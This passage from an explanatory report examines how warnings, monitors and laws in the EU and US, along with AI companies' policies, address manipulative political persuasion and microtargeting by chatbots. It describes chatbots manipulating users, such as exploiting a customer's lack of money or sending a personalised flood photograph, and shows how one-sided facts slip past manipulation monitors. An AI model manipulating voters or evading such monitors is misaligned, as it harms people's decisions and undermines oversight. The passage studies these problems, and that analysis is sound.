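One-sided facts are the most serious of these problems because they seem to be what persuades people. A monitor that looks for flattery, threats or false urgency would miss the leaflet about the four repaired flood gates, which contains none of them. To detect the omission, the monitor would need information about the other seven gates.

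Persuaders could also wait for people to stop paying attention to warnings. All the tests of warnings, labels, exercises and monitors measured effects within a single session. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people get used to repeated warnings, although varying how the warnings look slows this. A monitor that halves a chatbot's influence in the first week of an election campaign may do little by the end.

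### False alarms and distrust of accurate messages

A warning can also do harm if it makes people reject good information, and the evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label had no significant effect on how accurate people thought a message was. But Altay and Gilardi, whom they cite, found that people distrusted headlines with an AI label even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Teaching people about manipulation in advance looks safer. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, found that such teaching made people better at judging information without making them more distrustful in general.

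After their first study, Carrella and colleagues removed government ads about measures such as those against COVID-19, because the popup might have made sound scientific advice look suspect. A health authority that tailored an accurate vaccination leaflet would trigger the same warning as a dishonest campaign.

When manipulation is rarer, a larger share of a monitor's alarms are false. In the group that could dismiss the warnings, the cartoon dog's software flagged about 8.7 of the 10 planned manipulative replies per person. It also flagged about four of the other 18 replies, few of which seem to have contained any manipulation, so roughly a third of its 13 alarms were probably false. If only one reply in 28 were manipulative and the software's error rates stayed the same, it would raise about seven alarms, six of them false. People would then learn either to ignore the warnings or to distrust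 a chatbot that rarely manipulates them.

The DISARM experiment can't show which of these would happen, because everyone in it talked to a manipulative chatbot. Trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups, but people who had used the interface lost more of their belief that such assistants have users' interests at heart. Researchers could measure a monitor's drawbacks by randomly assigning people to an honest or a manipulative chatbot, with or without the monitor, and counting how often they reject good advice as well as bad.

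## Laws and company rules on manipulative targeting

A warning helps only people who take notice of it. A law can instead stop a campaign from using information about people's beliefs, from choosing its audience with that information, or from hiding that it did so. A law can also ban manipulative techniques directly, but such a ban is much harder to enforce. The European Union has rules of all these kinds, and the main ones are:

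| EU rule | What it restricts | What a regulator has to prove | Applies since |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 9 | Using data that reveal beliefs | Someone used such data without consent or another exception | May 2018 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26(3) | Showing ads on the basis of such data | A platform chose the audience this way | February 2024 |
| Political advertising regulation, Article 18 | Targeting political ads online | The sender had no valid consent, got the data elsewhere or used forbidden profiling | October 2025 |
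| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative techniques | The technique, a distorted decision and likely significant harm | February 2025 |

### Data about beliefs

The GDPR prohibits the use of personal data revealing "political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs" unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, a party's use of data on its own members, and information that a person has "manifestly made public". In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition can cover data that reveal something sensitive only indirectly. A campaign therefore probably can't avoid the rule by having software guess a voter's politics from their shopping.

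The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, has broken a rule of this kind. In 2023, it ran ads on X in the Netherlands to promote its bill against child sexual abuse material, which critics call "chat control" because it could lead to the scanning of private messages. According to the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, which filed a complaint, the Commission excluded users interested in terms such as "brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Giorgia Meloni" and "Christian". noyb argued that the Commission was using these terms to avoid conservative and right-wing users, even though an interest in one of them isn't an explicit political opinion.

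The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the Commission had processed the data illegally. It applied a separate regulation that closely resembles the GDPR, and held the Commission responsible even though the ads ran on X. The supervisor issued only a reprimand because the Commission had already stopped. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data, watchdog finds* (2024), said the Commission took note of the decision and would assess it.

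According to noyb's case log, *C073-01 European Commission*, the decision came on 13 December 2024, about 13 months after the complaint. A reprimand that takes a year is little use against a six-week election campaign. But the supervisor only had to find that the Commission had used data about political views without a legal basis, not that the ads were manipulative or had changed anyone's mind about the bill.

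### Choosing who sees a message

The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses the GDPR's sensitive categories of personal data, even if the user consents. Breaches are hard to detect from outside the platform. The research group AI Forensics reported that major brands and public and financial institutions appeared to have targeted ads this way on X. Agence Europe's *Nine civil society organisations urge European Commission to open a new investigation* describes the complaint that followed.

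The political advertising regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), is stricter. It covers messages by or for political actors, and other messages "liable and designed to influence" a vote or a law, including a local referendum. Opinions that people express in a personal capacity are exempt. A sender may use personal data to target such a message online only if:

- whoever controls the data collected them from the person concerned
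- that person explicitly consented to their use for political advertising, separately from any other purpose
- the targeting involves no profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions

The same conditions apply to software that uses personal data to decide who sees an ad. A website must also offer an equivalent service without political ads to people who refuse consent. Newsletters to members and subscribers are exempt if the sender doesn't use personal data to choose who gets which message. The regulation applies in full from 10 October 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/900*.

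Suppose the campaign to buy out the water company used its note about Ruth's flood to send her one of the four messages online. The campaign would meet the first condition, because Ruth gave the canvasser this information herself, but not the second, because she never agreed to its use for political advertising. Any of the four messages would therefore be unlawful, even the one that gives accurate figures and honestly explains why she received them. Hardly any account of manipulation would condemn that message.

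The rule's breadth fits its purpose, which is to protect Ruth's control over her data rather than the quality of her reasoning. The rule is also fairly easy to apply, because the campaign either has her consent or doesn't. Article 18 covers only online advertising, so it would not apply to a paper leaflet put through her door, although the GDPR could still apply to the campaign's note.

The rule does less to limit chatbots. In the UK experiment, personal information made the conversations so little more persuasive that a campaign could collect none in advance and keep nearly all of the effect. Ruth might also mention the flood during the conversation, and it is unclear whether a chatbot that then used it would be "targeting" her. The regulation defines targeting as using personal data to address an ad to a specific person or group, which fits a single ad better than a conversation.

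### Why Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the regulation applied, and Meta did the same in July 2025. Google said it couldn't reliably identify political ads at scale because the regulation's definition covers so many issues, and that there was no reliable data on all local elections. Meta called the requirements unworkable. Both companies had stopped carrying the ads by October 2025.

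Critics say the withdrawal mainly hurts new parties and small charities, which lack the followers and press coverage of established ones. It also leaves researchers with fewer ads to study in the companies' public archives. Defenders of the regulation reply that it doesn't ban political ads, so the companies could have kept selling them without personal targeting. For people who object to microtargeting itself, the withdrawal is a gain, because two of the largest sellers no longer offer it for politics.

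The companies' complaint is partly justified, because even an untargeted political ad needs a label and records. But a platform that refuses political ads still has to recognise them, so leaving the market doesn't solve the problem Google described. The withdrawal also covers only paid messages, so politicians can still post for free on Facebook and YouTube, where the platforms' software decides who sees the posts.

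### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only under further conditions. In *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the European Commission says that all of the conditions must hold at once and that authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The guidelines are non-binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

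The case of the chatbot that sent Ruth the photograph on the anniversary of her flood shows how hard the conditions are to meet. The campaign clearly used an AI system, so the case depends on the other three.

The **technique** condition is probably the easiest to prove. One of the Commission's examples is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data or exploits their vulnerabilities. Nobody has to have intended the manipulation, because the ban also covers systems that learned it in training. This avoids the difficulty that some philosophical accounts have with a chatbot that lacks intentions. However, the Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions. An authority would need the chatbot's records to establish why it chose that photograph and that date.

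**Distortion of behaviour.** The technique must have the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person. It has to appreciably reduce her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes a decision she would not otherwise have made. The authority doesn't have to prove that Ruth changed her vote, only that such an effect was likely. It would normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, but it can consider the individual's reaction if a message is highly personalised. This matters here because the date means nothing to the average voter.

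But a minor influence is not enough, so the authority would have to argue that the photograph was likely to have had a substantial effect on Ruth. She already distrusted the company and might well have voted yes anyway, and the ballot is secret. Evidence about other voters may not help much either. If support is spread evenly from 0 to 100, as in the referendum example, a photograph that raised it by three points would change three votes in a hundred.

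**Significant harm.** The case would most likely fail on this condition. The distorted decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to Ruth, another person or a group. The Commission mainly has physical, psychological, financial and economic harm in mind, and considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. If the buyout raised Ruth's water bill by a few euros a month, that would hardly be significant. The photograph might distress her badly, but on a literal reading the harm must result from her decision, not from the photograph.

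The authority could argue instead that a manipulated referendum harms the whole town. The guidelines mention wider harm to society, but mostly as something that adds to the harm individuals suffer. If the authority treated the result of the vote as the harm, it would also have to decide that the buyout was a bad idea, which is the question the voters were supposed to settle.

The campaigner's lie that the company plans to abandon the flood gates would meet the same obstacle, even though it is plainly deceptive. The ban applies more clearly when a bad decision injures someone, for example if a chatbot falsely convinced Ruth that her street couldn't flood and she was hurt after ignoring an evacuation order.

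This condition also means the ban allows some manipulation for a person's own good. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because temporary discomfort isn't significant harm. Someone who objects to manipulation because it fails to respect autonomy would still object to this chatbot, so the ban is closer to the objection that manipulation harms people's welfare.

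A second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a distorted decision and significant harm. Ruth's memory of the flood is not a vulnerability of this kind, although the Commission says the first ban can cover other kinds of vulnerability. The airline customer in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues comes closer, because the chatbot used the customer's lack of money to promote the worse offer. Whether losing $270 counts as significant harm probably depends on how poor the customer is.

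### Whether authorities enforce the ban

The bans on manipulation and exploitation have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules on enforcing them were to apply only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). When the Commission published the report in May, member states were still choosing the authorities that would enforce the bans. Most of those consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices, partly because they had no experience of applying it.

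The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives August 2025 as the date the bans became enforceable. The dates seem to differ because the provisions on fines began to apply a year before those on the authorities' investigative powers. The think tank also found that, a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them.

A law amending the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed duties for high-risk AI systems and added prohibitions, as described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It did not postpone the ban on manipulation. The added prohibitions concern AI-made sexual images of people who haven't consented and child sexual abuse material, and have applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

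### Secrecy

Other EU rules require disclosure. Under the political advertising regulation, anyone who uses personal data to target a political ad online must tell its recipients which groups it is aimed at, what kinds of data the targeting uses and whether an AI system helped to target or deliver it. A campaign that had Ruth's consent would still have to explain why she was seeing the ad. The AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI.

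The experiments on warnings and labels give little reason to expect such notices to make people much harder to persuade. Another provision of the regulation, which may matter more, lets journalists, approved researchers, election observers, civil society groups and political actors request the targeting information. An opponent could use it to find out that a candidate was making different promises to different groups, and reply. This partly answers the objection that targeting hides claims from the people best able to criticise them. But the records describe audiences and methods of selection, so they may not show what a chatbot said to each voter.

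### The United States

American law protects much of what the EU restricts. The First Amendment gives political speech the strongest protection, and the government generally needs a compelling reason and a narrowly written law to restrict it because of its content.

The First Amendment gives even commercial targeting some protection. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing unless the doctor agreed. Sales representatives used the records to fit their pitch to each doctor. The Court objected that the law restricted particular speakers and a particular purpose, while others could use the same records. It suggested that a broader privacy law with only a few exceptions would have been easier to defend. A general limit on collecting data about beliefs might therefore survive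 in court more easily than a ban on political microtargeting. Representative Anna Eshoo introduced a bill for such a ban in 2020, but it did not pass.

State privacy laws leave large gaps for politics. Virginia's law, for example, requires consent to use data that reveals religious beliefs, but it doesn't list political opinions as sensitive. A 2022 amendment also added political organisations to the nonprofits the law exempts. In Virginia, the buyout campaign could keep its note about Ruth without breaking this law.

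Many states have instead passed laws on election deepfakes. These laws mostly cover faked images or recordings of candidates, so they would seldom apply to a real photograph or a persuasive chat. Some have also failed in court. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election content because it probably violated the First Amendment.

Rules against secrecy are more modest. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to influence someone's vote while misleading them about whether it is a bot, but a clear disclosure is enough to comply. The Federal Communications Commission decided in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. Neither rule limits the information a bot may have about the voter.

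A serious argument for the American approach is that a government able to punish manipulative political messages can also use that power against its opponents. In the example of Ruth, this could happen if an authority treated the referendum result as the harm, because it would then be judging the voters' choice.

### Rules made by AI companies

An AI company can refuse political work that a government couldn't ban, because the First Amendment limits the government, not private companies. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. The 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, were less restrictive. They allowed a model to write a general political speech or slogan, but not content that exploited the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their political views. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised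 the Model Spec around five broad values, including human agency.

In September 2025, Anthropic relaxed its general ban on campaign and lobbying content but continued to forbid deception, disruption of democratic processes, and the targeting of voters. Under this policy, a campaign could ask Claude for a leaflet about flood gates, but not for one built on a profile of Ruth. Unlike the EU, which also restricts targeting, Anthropic doesn't make Ruth's consent the deciding factor.

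Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers what a model can do rather than what customers may ask for. In September 2025, the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse the model to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A chatbot that manipulated a few voters would fall far below it.

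OpenAI had gone in the other direction a few months earlier. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion among the dangerous capabilities the company would test for before releasing a model. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. It said that persuasion didn't fit the framework's criteria for severe risks and that it would deal with the problem through the Model Spec, limits on political use and investigations of misuse.

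OpenAI's reasons are plausible. Most of the harm from persuasion comes from how people use it, and a high score on a persuasion test doesn't show whether a model gives good reasons or manipulates. But usage rules apply after release, and they depend on the company noticing violations. A test before release would at least let the public know how persuasive a new model is. The October 2025 policy also prohibits both honest and dishonest campaigning, so it can't show whether the model itself is becoming more manipulative.

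Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such efforts remain voluntary. A company can therefore drop a test, as OpenAI did, or relax a ban, as Anthropic did, without outside approval.

### Advertising based on chatbot conversations

Companies that sell ads can profit from what people tell chatbots. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads and other content. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about religion, politics, health or sexual orientation to select ads. The change didn't initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. When OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the ads wouldn't appear near conversations about politics or health, and that it wouldn't give advertisers access to conversations.

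These promises are narrower than they sound. A company that leaves out political conversations can still learn someone's politics, because GPT-4o could often infer political leanings from posts on other subjects. OpenAI's promise about placement covers where an ad appears, not what the company uses to select it. A chatbot company that keeps conversations from advertisers can still match ads to people itself.

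EU law would restrict some of this. The GDPR covers conversations that reveal political or religious beliefs, and a political ad chosen on the basis of a chat would need separate consent under the political advertising regulation. The Digital Services Act's limit is less certain to apply, because it concerns online platforms, which the Act defines as services that spread users' content to the public, and a private chat doesn't do that. In the United States, much of the protection depends on companies keeping their own promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives users about how it uses their data, but a company that announces a change openly is much harder to challenge.
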